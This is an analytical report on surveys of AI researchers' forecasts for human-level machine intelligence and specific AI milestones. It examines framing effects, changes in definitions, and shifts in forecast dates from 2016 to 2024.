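Very different groups could produce a 50% date of 2060. Everyone in a group might expect human-level machine intelligence at about that time, or a third might say 2035, a third 2060 and a third 2150. In the second case, most of the group will be badly wrong whatever happens.

Zhang and colleagues plot 50 of the individual curves, chosen at random, but they tabulate individual answers only for the panel, which answered the stricter 2016 question. Of these people, 27 gave the number of years until a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Their median answer was 40 years and their mean was 125, so a few must have answered several centuries. Another 22 gave the probability that it would exist within 40 years. Their median was 10% and their mean was 25%, so some thought it far more likely than the typical respondent did.

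Researchers do not seem to realise how much they disagree. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that more than half of the 2016 respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. When AI Impacts repeated the question in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

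### Years or probabilities

Zhang and colleagues measured the framing effect with a linear regression whose outcome was the logarithm of the time until each person's 50% date. In the model with all their predictors, the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing, in which people give years, was −0.570 (standard error 0.195).

The paper mistakenly describes this as a timeline "57% shorter". A coefficient on a log scale is close to a percentage change only when it is small. Here the coefficient is −0.570, and e^(−0.570) is about 0.57, so the timelines were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. For someone who would have said 50 years in the fixed-years framing, the corrected figure implies about 28 years in the other framing, while the published one implies about 21. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 61% shorter.

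A 43% difference has a large effect on the group forecast. If the combined figure of 41 years lies midway between the two framings on a log scale, their 50% dates would be roughly 2050 and 2074. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the 2060 date depends heavily on the mix of questions.

Zhang and colleagues warn that none of the significant results in these regressions, including this one, would survive a Holm correction for multiple comparisons, and they ask anyone who cites the results to repeat the warning. When researchers test many predictors at once, some will look significant by chance, so the correction sets a stricter standard. The framing coefficient has a p-value of about 0.004. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives about 0.06 for the 16 predictors in the full model, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Correcting across all three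 of their models would push it higher.

The 2019 result is only suggestive on its own, but the other surveys found the same effect. In 2016, Grace and colleagues estimated a coefficient of −0.34, which means timelines about 29% shorter. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 17 years, compared with 34 for those who gave probabilities. According to AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, the pattern also appeared among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who helped test the 2016 questions. AI Impacts calls the evidence for a general bias "modest" and had not seen the bias outside its own work, although the 2016 paper cites earlier forecasting research that documented differences between the two framings.

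The size of the effect seems to depend on how distant the event is. The table gives median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which also asked when machines could do particular jobs better and more cheaply than people.

| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Probability in the other framing |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 50% within 10 years |
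| Surgeon's job | 30 | 20% within 20 years, 50% within 50 |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 10% within 50 years |
| Every task | 40 | 30% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 90 | 3% within 50 years |

The two framings gave matching estimates of when there would be a 50% chance that truck drivers' work could be automated. For AI researchers' work, respondents who gave years put the chance of automation within half a century at 50%, while those who gave probabilities put it at 10%. In 2016, self-driving vehicles were already on test roads, so researchers could base their estimates on what they had seen. They had much less evidence about the automation of their own profession, so the wording of the question may have influenced their answers more.

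Nobody has established why the error runs in this direction. Katja Grace described the effect in *Things I believe about making surveys, after making some surveys*, and a reader suggested in the comments that people hold several rough forecasts with no clear weights between them. Suppose a researcher can imagine a fast path, with a 50% chance by 2045, and a slow one, with a 50% chance by 2100. If asked how soon the chance could reach 50%, the researcher thinks of the fast path and answers 2045. If asked how likely the event is by 2045, the researcher looks for a probability that holds on either path, and so gives the lower one. This explanation fits the direction of the effect and its growth with distance, but it is untested, and another commenter doubted that people choose among their rough forecasts so systematically.

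Grace adds that people consistently give a different year for a 10% chance when the question also mentions 50% and 90%.

### Who expected it sooner

Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected human-level machine intelligence sooner than those with one from North America. Zhang and colleagues put the difference at 49%, but their coefficients of −0.472 in the model with only demographic variables and −0.495 in the full model correspond to timelines 38% and 39% shorter. They also write that only the framing was a significant predictor in the full model, but their table marks the Asian coefficient as significant there too (p < 0.05). The warning about multiple comparisons applies more strongly to this result than to the framing effect, because the p-values for the Asian coefficient are only a little below 0.05.

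The difference is still probably real, since it appears in the other surveys. It was larger and highly significant in 2016, when respondents educated in Asia gave timelines about 65% shorter than respondents educated in North America did. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the other respondents as a group.

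Where people work now cannot explain the whole difference. In 2019, 39% of survey respondents had a first degree from Asia but only 12% worked there, so most of the Asian-educated group had moved elsewhere. A first degree also doesn't always show where someone comes from. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that it misclassifies up to 20% of people, and such errors would usually make a difference between regions look smaller than it is.

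Asian-educated researchers were slightly underrepresented among respondents, but with a 38% regional difference in forecasts, adjusting for this would make the headline forecast of 2060 less than a year earlier.

No other characteristic convincingly predicted the date, including citation counts, whether respondents worked in academia or industry, years since their first degree, and the conference where they had published. Grace and colleagues had likewise found no relationship with citations or seniority in 2016. Familiarity with AI safety research did not predict the date either, although one might expect people who follow that research to worry about an early arrival. Whether respondents expected the long-run effect on humanity to be good or bad also made little difference (the estimate was −0.028), which is some evidence against the idea that enthusiasm or fear influenced the dates they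 gave.

The coefficient for women and people of other genders was larger, at −0.369, which means timelines about 31% shorter than men's. This difference is only a little smaller than the one for Asian respondents, but it was not significant because there were so few women and people of other genders. In one model, people with no recorded answer on AI safety familiarity gave significantly shorter timelines. This result is hard to interpret and may be a chance finding of the kind the correction is meant to remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest that so few results remained significant either because none of these variables predicts timelines well or because the models had too many variables for 289 people.

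### No link with the milestone forecasts

If researchers forecast human-level machine intelligence by thinking about the milestones leading to it, those who expected the milestones early should also have expected human-level machine intelligence early. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 782 milestone forecasts from 266 respondents. They checked whether the time until a respondent's 50% date for human-level machine intelligence predicted the time until their 50% date for each milestone, with both times on a log scale.

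Each respondent forecast only three milestones, and some milestones are harder than others, so the comparison had to account for which ones each person was given. One model used fixed effects, which compare only forecasts of the same milestone. This keeps a respondent from looking more optimistic just because they were given laundry folding rather than theorem proving. The other model used random effects, which treat the differences between milestones as random variation around an average.

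A coefficient of 1 would mean that respondents who put human-level machine intelligence twice as far away also put the milestones twice as far away. The estimates were 0.067 with fixed effects (p = 0.695) and 0.045 with random effects (p = 0.785). A coefficient of 0.067 means that respondents who doubled the time to human-level machine intelligence put the milestones only 5% further away. Given the standard error, the result is consistent with a moderate relationship, in which the milestones would be about 30% further away, but not with a nearly proportional one.

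This suggests that most respondents did not reason from milestones to human-level machine intelligence, but forecasts this erratic make any correlation look weaker than it is. It can also be sensible to separate the two questions, because the date for 90% of all tasks depends on the hard tasks, and a robot that can fold shirts may be little help in predicting when machines will do those. Someone could expect rapid progress on games and translation and still believe that the remaining work will take a century.

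The 2016 survey has more direct evidence that people answer the general question without working through particular cases. Some respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated, and then forecast the automation of all occupations. They gave much later dates than people who forecast "every task" directly. The answers also conflict, because in the table above machines can do every task ten years before they can do the job of an AI researcher, which consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues list thinking through specific examples as one possible cause of the later dates, along with differences in wording and the possibility that people took "occupations" to include more physical work.

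Zhang and colleagues plan to score the milestone forecasts once their outcomes are known, and to see whether the more accurate forecasters also give different dates for human-level machine intelligence. Because the milestone forecasts were not correlated with those dates, milestones arriving sooner than respondents expected would not imply that the same people would have moved their 2060 date earlier by a similar proportion.

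### Is there a belief behind the date?

A sceptic could argue that respondents had no date in mind until the survey asked for one, since a settled belief should not depend this much on the framing. Many respondents had given the subject little thought. In 2016, 33% said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 39% said "a lot" or "a great deal".

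The people who run these surveys largely accept this. Grace and colleagues write that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question change the answers a lot, then even the combined answer to any one version is not an accurate guide. Katja Grace goes further in *Things I believe about making surveys, after making some surveys*, where she writes that one of the strongest findings of the 2016 survey was that such surveys are unlikely to be a reliable guide to the future, though she still counts the answers as "some evidence".

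The defence of these forecasts is that rough guesses can be informative when combined across many people and more than one wording of the question. Grace points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey method that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, usually unacknowledged ones made by whoever is deciding. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better, but recommends treating them as a reason for closer analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers.

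Averaging helps when errors run in opposite directions. If some respondents guess too early and others too late, their mistakes partly cancel out. The same is true of the two framings if fixed-probabilities gives dates that are too early and fixed-years gives dates that are too late. But if both framings give dates that are wrong in the same direction, the average will be too, and surveying more people won't fix it. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so the combined date is a compromise between two answers, with no evidence that the correct date lies between them.

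A change over time is easier to interpret than a single date, provided the surveys use the same questions and mix of framings. In 2023, the 50% point was 34 years away even under the framing that gave the later date, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast from 2022. Framing alone could not have produced that shift, so researchers' expectations had changed, even if neither date was a good forecast.

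## How the forecasts compare with 2016 and with later surveys

New respondents in 2019 gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In 2016, a similar group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2058. Zhang and colleagues interpret the similar dates as a sign that expert opinion was stable. That may be right, but the two groups read different definitions, and the small panel that read the same definition twice gave a date 14 years later the second time. AI Impacts has since repeated the 2016 questions in three more surveys, which show when opinion began to change.

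### Two samples, three years apart

Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 survey's forecast with their median parameters method to match the 2019 calculation. This gave 2058, rather than the 2061 that Grace and colleagues had originally reported. On that basis, the forecast moved two years later between the surveys, from 2058 to 2060. Comparing 2060 with the original 2061 would make it seem to have moved a year earlier.

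The table gives the matched dates for the two full samples and for the 49 panel members who made a usable forecast in both years.

| Chance | 2016 sample | 2019 new sample | Panel in 2016 | Panel in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 30% | 2045 | 2047 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 50% | 2058 | 2060 | 2062 | 2076 |
| 70% | 2074 | 2076 | 2077 | 2097 |
| 90% | 2106 | 2107 | 2105 | 2134 |

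Zhang and colleagues compared the curves of the two full samples over the years 2019 to 2080 using two statistics. The Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the curves, was 1.8 years. This is roughly how far one curve would have to shift in time to match the other. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the widest vertical gap between the curves, was 4.3 percentage points. Based on the published probabilities, that gap occurs in the late 2040s.

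Any two groups of people will differ somewhat by chance, so the team used randomization inference to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. A computer shuffles the forecasts between the two survey years many times and measures the gap after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. It was 0.597 for the Wasserstein distance and 0.648 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, so more than half of the shuffles differed by at least as much as 2016 and 2019 did.

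This rules out a large change in the answers but not a moderate one. When the team repeated the test with everyone who answered in 2019, including the panel, the Wasserstein distance rose to 2.9 years, and 29% of shuffles still matched or exceeded it. Judging by how slowly the p-value falls, the curves would probably have had to lie five or six years apart for the difference to be significant. Zhang and colleagues write that the lack of a difference "shows stability", which is too strong a conclusion from this kind of test, since it could have missed a shift of three or four years in either direction.

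The two surveys were about three years and four months apart. If researchers had kept the same date in mind, their forecast wait for the technology should have fallen from 42 years to about 39. If they had always thought it was some four decades away, the wait should have stayed at 42 years and the date should have moved to 2061. The forecast wait in the later survey was 41 years, which is closer to the second pattern. But the two patterns differ by only about three years, which is less than the survey could detect.

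The answer also depends on how the forecasts are combined. Averaging probabilities gives a 50% date of 2061 for the 2016 answers and, according to Zhang and colleagues, one very close to 2060 for the 2019 answers. By that calculation the wait fell from 45 years to about 41, as one would expect if respondents had kept to their date. The observation that the technology came no closer in those three years therefore holds under the other method but not this one.

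### What an unchanged date can hide

The 2019 definition should be easier to satisfy than the 2016 one, so a group with the same views should have given an earlier date under the new wording. The 2019 respondents gave a slightly later date, so they may have been more sceptical than the 2016 respondents by a wider margin than the headline figures suggest. If the easier definition made forecasts ten years earlier, for example, a date of 2060 under the new wording would correspond to 2070 under the old.

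Nobody knows how much the change in definition affected the forecasts. The team could have measured this by giving the old definition to a random half of the new sample, but they gave it only to the panel.

In 2019 the panel, which was given the stricter 2016 definition, put the 50% date at 2076, 16 years later than the new sample's date under the easier definition. The same people's date had already been four years later than the full sample's in 2016, which leaves about 12 years to explain. The stricter definition could account for all of that, but so could a change of mind within the panel, and with 49 people, chance could account for a good deal of it. The data cannot separate these explanations.

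Differences in definition also complicate comparisons with surveys before 2016. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on the timing of human-level AI or something like it, the oldest from 1972. No group forecast in them fell before 2030, and most fell between 2035 and 2050. From 2016 on, most fell between 2040 and 2070. Grace, writing about the 2016 results, found the later dates surprising given the progress in machine learning, but less so because her team had changed the definition, partly out of fear that earlier respondents had taken it to mean a fairly low level of performance. The definition became stricter in 2016 and the forecasts were later, but when it became easier to meet in 2019, the forecast barely changed. Researchers' opinion may therefore have shifted towards later dates in 2019 if definitions affect forecasts as much as they logically should, but if respondents mostly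 ignore the details of a definition, their opinion did not change.

### The people who answered in both years

A panel of researchers answered the same question in both 2016 and 2019, so changes in their forecasts can't be due to different definitions or to differences between researchers who published in 2015 and those who published in 2018. Zhang and colleagues believed they were the first to compare forecasts of AI progress from the same people in this way. The panel's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Its 90% date moved the most, from 2105 to 2134, while its 10% date became only five years later.

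This change was not statistically significant in the team's tests. The Wasserstein distance between the panel's two curves was 6.5 years (p = 0.101), and the widest gap was 18.7 percentage points (p = 0.111). Both differences are much larger than those between the full samples, but chance is also much more likely to produce differences this large in a group of 49. Comparing only the years before 2080 understates the Wasserstein distance, because the two curves are still 18 percentage points apart when the comparison stops.

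The raw answers are more informative. Each of the 49 respondents had the same question framing in both years. Of these, 27 estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and 22 estimated the probability within a given number of years. All times in the table run from the date of the survey.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **27 people who gave years** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
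| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| **22 people who gave probabilities** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Among the 27 panel members who gave years, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from about 2063 to about 2059, which suggests that their forecasts became slightly more optimistic, if they changed at all. But among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years fell by more than half. The 40-year window ended three years later in the 2019 survey than in the 2016 one, so people whose views had stayed the same should have given slightly higher probabilities.

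Zhang and colleagues tested each group with a version of the Wilcoxon signed rank test that allows for each person having given three answers. The test ranks the changes in people's answers by size and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls. For the people who gave years, the p-value was 0.86, which is no sign of a consistent change in either direction. The drop in their median from 47 years to 40 is therefore no better evidence of optimism than the 14-year shift is of pessimism. For the people who gave probabilities, the p-value was 0.03.

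That second result deserves some weight, because both the medians and the means fell at all three horizons (the mean for the 40-year question fell from 42% to 25%). It is still fragile, because testing two groups gives two chances of finding a difference, and the usual correction doubles the smaller p-value to 0.051, just over the conventional limit. There is also no obvious reason why a real change of mind should be confined to one group. AI Impacts had split the 2016 respondents in half to decide who saw which framing, so both halves should have heard the same news about AI and drawn similar conclusions.

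People who gave years moved their 10% date from about 2033 to about 2039, and people who gave probabilities lowered their estimates for the next ten and twenty years. Both changes suggest that the panel may have become more doubtful that the technology would arrive soon. The two groups disagree on whether the 50% date, the figure usually quoted, moved earlier or later.

The 22 people in the probabilities group moved the 50% date for all 49 people 14 years later, although the other 27 hardly changed their forecasts. These 22 never gave a 50% date, so the team had to estimate one by extending a gamma curve far beyond their last answers. The typical person in the group put the chance within 40 years at 22% in 2016 and at 10% in 2019. A curve drawn through the group's median answers for 20 and 40 years reaches 50% after about 94 years with the 2016 figures and after about 170 years with the 2019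 ones, so a drop of 12 percentage points at 40 years moves the extrapolated date by more than 70 years. Pooling the shape and scale values of all 49 people and taking medians greatly reduces this effect, but the later curves still make the combined date later.

The panel is so small that its results depend heavily on the choice of average. For the people who gave years, the mean wait until a 50% chance fell from 453 years to 125 because of a few very large answers in 2016.

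The shift from 2062 to 2076 does not show that researchers in general pushed their forecasts back by 14 years. The change is within the range of chance, it comes from fewer than half of a small group, and most of it comes from a part of the curve for which those people gave no forecasts. There is some evidence that a number of experienced researchers thought rapid success less likely in 2019 than in 2016. Zhang and colleagues recommend following larger groups for longer, partly to find out whether the shift they saw was real.

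### The question about occupations

In 2016 the team asked about human-level AI in three ways because they expected the wording to influence the answers. They asked about every task and about all occupations. According to AI Impacts, they also asked researchers how much of the way to human performance their own subfield had come since they joined it, so that the team could extrapolate a date from the rate of progress.

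The forecast for automating all occupations reached a 10% probability after 20 years and 50% after 122 years, in about 2138. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected most things sooner, but their forecast still took 104 years to reach 50%, compared with 169 years for those educated in North America. Forecasts for tasks and occupations differed most in the near term, among respondents who gave probabilities. Their median probability within 20 years was 10% for every task and 0.01% for every occupation.

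Zhang and colleagues print no forecasting question of this kind from 2019. The questions they do print cover human-level or high-level machine intelligence, the milestones, and the effects on humanity. The 2019 date therefore comes only from asking directly, the approach that produced the earlier dates in 2016, and there is no second figure to show whether a different wording might have moved it by decades.

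The omission also complicates the comparison of definitions. In 2019, the new sample was told to think of the tasks in O*NET, a database of what people do in existing jobs. If that led some of them to picture actual occupations, they might have given later dates, as people thinking about occupations seem to have done in 2016. That could have cancelled out the effect of the lower threshold of 90%, which would tend to make dates earlier. This is speculation, but a question about occupations in the same survey would have helped to test it.

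### The surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a survey that ran from June to August 2022. The respondents were again recent NeurIPS and ICML authors, and almost all of the questions were identical to those of 2016. The report mentions the GovAI survey only to explain that Zhang and her co-authors had reworded many questions, including the definition, which makes much of their data hard to compare directly.

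The next edition ran in October 2023, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions were again nearly identical. Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 responses, compared with about 700 the year before.

AI Impacts carried out a fourth edition in December 2024, but it did not appear until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main results. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. All four editions use the 2016 definition of high-level machine intelligence.

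| Survey | Definition | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | High-level | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2019, new sample | Human-level | 2060 | 41 | Not asked |
| 2019, panel | High-level | 2076 | 57 | Not asked |
| June–August 2022 | High-level | 2059 or 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | High-level | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | High-level | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

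The first row uses the original figure of 2061 because AI Impacts uses it in its own series. The 2022 result has been published with two different dates, probably because of rounding. Portfolio gives 2059, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives 2060 and so reports a 13-year shift to 2047.

These are the dates at which a combined curve crosses 50%, although the same review calls them median estimates, which suggests that half of the researchers named an earlier year. The individual curves vary very widely. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a post that introduced the 2022 findings, says that almost every combination of date and probability was endorsed by someone. The post also offers the anonymised answers for download, so outsiders can combine the 2022 forecasts by other methods.

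### When the dates began to move

The 50% date stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to the summer of 2022. The 2019 survey fits this pattern despite its different definition, and it fills what would otherwise be a six-year gap. The date then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before October 2023, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that.

People who answered in mid-2022 could have known about OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, and DeepMind's Gopher, published in 2021, but they gave about the same 50% date as people who had answered before either existed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between that survey and the next, which showed a large change. AI Impacts calls the fourteen months between the two surveys "eventful". The new systems were probably the main reason for the shift, but the surveys included no question about people's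 reasons for their views, and the money and attention that followed could also have changed forecasts.

Part of the drop could come from a change in who answered, since the 2023 survey added four venues and authors at general AI conferences may have expected faster progress than authors at NeurIPS and ICML. Adding venues does not explain the next change, because the 2024 survey used six venues again and the date still came forward by five years.

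The forecasts for occupations also moved over this period, but less steadily. Between 2016 and 2022 the 50% date moved 26 years later, from about 2138 to 2164, while the forecast for all tasks hardly changed. It then moved 48 years earlier in a single round, to 2116, a forecast that *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* bases on 774 responses. By December 2024 it was 2098. As with the panel, dates this distant are mostly extrapolation, and a swing of a few decades may reflect only a small change in what people wrote about the next fifty years. Both forecasts have moved earlier since 2022, which makes it harder to attribute the change to the wording of one question.

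Even in the latest survey, the forecasts for the two questions are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and in how the questions were asked contribute to it. The change in forecasts over time is therefore better supported than any of the dates. Anyone who says that researchers expect machines to match people by 2042 has to explain why the same survey gives 2098 for something that should be no harder.

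The 2019 date can still be compared with the later ones, with some care. If respondents in the new 2019 sample had read the stricter definition, they would presumably have given 2060 or later, leaving aside the instruction about disasters. The drop from that date to 2042 would then be at least 18 years. This assumes that respondents were consistent, but the 2016 answers about tasks and occupations give good reason to doubt that.

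The December 2024 forecasts were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and AI had changed a good deal in the meantime. The 2019 forecasts were even older when they were published. Portfolio adds that the survey's authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues used for the sample.

Zhang and colleagues hoped repeated surveys might show whether forecasts change notably before a major advance, in which case the surveys could serve as a warning. In the one clear case so far, the change came after the advance. The 2019 panel's forecasts moved later, if at all, in the months before GPT-3, and the 2022 respondents' forecasts showed no sign of a shift a few months before ChatGPT.

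## When respondents expected specific milestones

The date for human-level machine intelligence barely moved between 2016 and 2019, but the dates for some individual achievements moved by decades. Each respondent forecast three of these milestones, chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues analysed 22 milestones for the new sample. Eighteen came from the 2016 survey, and the team added four after consulting AI researchers:

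- a robot assembles an IKEA chair faster than the median person
- a self-driving car drives more safely and efficiently than the median person
- a machine learning system finds a serious flaw in widely used software by reading its code
- a fully autonomous program beats the best human team in the final of DEF CON's Capture the Flag, a hacking contest

The team looked for milestones that people could easily understand, that would reveal something important about AI and that outsiders could confirm. They concede that they could not always meet all three criteria. Panel members received the same milestones they had forecast in 2016.

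An average of about 36 people forecast each milestone, ranging from 25 for a hit song to 45 for a mathematics contest. Roughly half of them gave years and half gave probabilities, so a median within one framing usually comes from fewer than 20 people. The paper counts four new milestones, but the questionnaire contains a fifth, beating human speedruns in open-world video games such as Minecraft. One results table gives it a date of 2025.5, but the tables of individual answers omit it.

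### How much the wordings settle

Some of the milestones are worded clearly. A robot must fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", which sets the skill, the speed and the standard of comparison. The song milestone is also fairly clear, because the system must produce the complete audio file and the song must reach the US Top 40. But it does not specify whether people may choose the best of a thousand attempts, or whether a song counts if listeners bought it mainly because a machine wrote it.

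The software milestone is defined more loosely. It requires a flaw "found primarily by a machine learning system reading the software's code", so a forecaster has to guess how somebody will later interpret "primarily" and "serious". The hacking milestone requires that the human team not make substantial use of AI tools, which may become hard to satisfy as such tools spread.

### From "feasible" to "achieved"

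The 2016 survey asked when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. The 2019 survey asked when the milestone would be "achieved and made public". The team made this change so that people could check the forecasts later, since it is much easier to tell whether a laboratory has reached a milestone than whether it could have.

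The 2019 test is harder to pass. A milestone can remain feasible for years before anyone achieves it, because the work is expensive or nobody sees a reason to do it, and a company may keep a success secret. A milestone cannot be achieved before it is feasible, so people whose views had not changed should have given the same date in 2019 or a later one.

This makes an earlier date in 2019 strong evidence that beliefs changed. A later date is ambiguous, because respondents may have become more pessimistic or may have allowed time for somebody to do the work. For example, the forecast for phone banking moved from 2022.4 to 2025.9. A bank could easily take three and a half years to introduce a system that was already feasible, so this shift is weak evidence of what researchers thought of the technology.

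Zhang and colleagues write that an earlier date makes it "certain" that beliefs changed. That would be true of a consistent person who answered two otherwise identical questions. But different people answered in 2019, and the team had also reworded some milestones, as a comparison with the list in Grace and colleagues shows:

| Milestone | 2016 wording | 2019 wording | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
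| Bestseller | A novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* list | A novel that reaches the list | Harder |
| History essay | For a high-school class | Ten pages, for a college class | Harder |
| LEGO | Any set, with non-specialised robot hardware | Any set, with specialised hardware | Easier |

The change to the bestseller milestone makes its earlier date more impressive. The change to the LEGO milestone makes its earlier date less impressive, because specialised hardware could bring the date forward even if respondents' beliefs about AI stayed the same.

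### The dates

The table gives the dates at which the combined forecast reaches 50%, using the median parameters method. The last column gives the shift under the mean probabilities method. A minus sign means the date moved earlier.

| Milestone | 2016 (feasible) | 2019 (achieved) | Shift in years | Shift, mean probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2059.9 | 2030.6 | −29.3 | −18.5 |
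| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2058.8 | 2034.1 | −24.7 | −14.7 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2056.0 | 2044.1 | −11.9 | −18.0 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2033.7 | 2024.3 | −9.4 | −2.3 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2034.8 | 2025.4 | −9.4 | −0.8 |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2038.9 | 2031.2 | −7.7 | +0.1 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2035.3 | 2028.4 | −6.9 | +2.0 |
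| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 2025.8 | 2024.8 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Write a history essay | 2025.3 | 2026.9 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Fold laundry | 2024.1 | 2026.2 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020.6 | 2022.8 | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| Handle phone banking | 2022.4 | 2025.9 | +3.5 | +1.5 |

Forecasts for 13 of the 18 repeated milestones moved earlier. The largest shift was for the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. Its problems have known solutions but are difficult even for the best young mathematicians. Among the new milestones, respondents expected the software flaw first (2024.8), followed by the hacking contest (2027.9), the self-driving car (2028.8) and the IKEA chair (2028.9).

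The 2019 respondents gave earlier dates for all 11 milestones that the 2016 group had placed after 2030, and later dates for five of the seven nearer ones. The dates covered 39 years in 2016, from Angry Birds to Putnam, but only 21 in 2019. Chance would produce some of this narrowing. Each milestone had few forecasts, so the latest dates in 2016 were probably late partly because those milestones happened to go to sceptical respondents, and a new group would tend to give less extreme answers.

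The count of 13 also depends heavily on the method. With mean probabilities, only seven of the 18 milestones moved earlier. The three largest shifts remain large, but most of the moderate ones shrink or reverse. The original 2016 paper by Grace and colleagues put the bestseller at 2049, which makes that shift about 15 years rather than 25.

The LEGO forecast shows how the median parameters method can mislead. In 2016, respondents who gave years expected a 50% chance of success in ten years, and those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 58%. Both answers point to roughly 2026, but the median parameters method gives 2035. The method takes the median of each parameter separately, so with only 35 people it can produce a curve that resembles hardly anybody's forecast. In 2019, the first group's answer was nine years and the second group's was 60%, so neither group had become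 noticeably more optimistic. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless use LEGO and the hit song as examples of growing optimism.

The panel produced a more extreme case. Only two of its members forecast when AI would be able to group unfamiliar images. In 2019, one gave this a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and the other gave it a 25% chance. The method combined these answers into a date of 2405.

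### Shorter horizons in the question

The team also shortened the periods in the fixed-years framing. Respondents gave the probability of each milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016, and within 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. Shorter periods suit milestones that people expect soon, but they may also have affected the answers, because unsure respondents can take the periods as a hint about when a milestone might plausibly happen. Someone inclined to answer "unlikely, possible, about even" may do so whatever the periods are.

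The Putnam forecasts look very much like this. In 2016 the median probabilities were 5% within ten years, 20% within 20 and 50% within 50. In 2019 they were 5% within one year, 20% within five and 50% within ten. The three medians were the same in both surveys, even though the longest period in 2019 was a fifth as long. This could be a coincidence, but it would be wrong to treat the whole 29-year shift as a change of mind.

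The 2016 and 2019 surveys both asked about a ten-year period, so their results can be compared directly. The median probability of success within ten years rose for at least 15 of the 18 milestones. Part of the rise is expected because the 2019 survey's period ends more than three years later, but many of the increases are too large for the later end date to explain. For the history essay, the median rose from 25% to 85%, even though the 2019 version of the task was harder.

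People who gave years were given the same three probabilities in both surveys, so the shorter horizons could not affect their answers. In this group, the median date for a 50% chance moved earlier for only seven of the 18 milestones. For the history essay, it went from seven years away to ten, the opposite of the change among people who gave probabilities. Respondents may still have grown more optimistic, since the harder test of "achieved" would push these dates later. But the results suggest that the changed years account for a good part of the apparent shift.

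The panel's answers are consistent with this. Members who gave years forecast slightly longer waits for the milestones in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04). Zhang and colleagues could not run the same test on the members who gave probabilities, because the years in the question had changed between the surveys.

Forecasts for five milestones (the Putnam competition, the bestseller, the theorems, the Atari games and the voice actor) moved earlier under both methods of combining them, and also among people who gave years. Among people who gave years, the median wait fell from 35 years to 12.5 for Putnam, from 30 to 15 for the bestseller and from 50 to 20 for the theorems. These five changes are the best supported in the survey, although each comparison involves only about 20 people in each survey year.

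### What the tests found

The team tested each milestone with the same shuffling method and two statistics it used for human-level machine intelligence. The Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two curves, was significant for three milestones: grouping images (p = 0.0002), Atari (p = 0.001) and Putnam (p = 0.012). The result for the bestseller was just above the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.055), despite a shift of 25 years.

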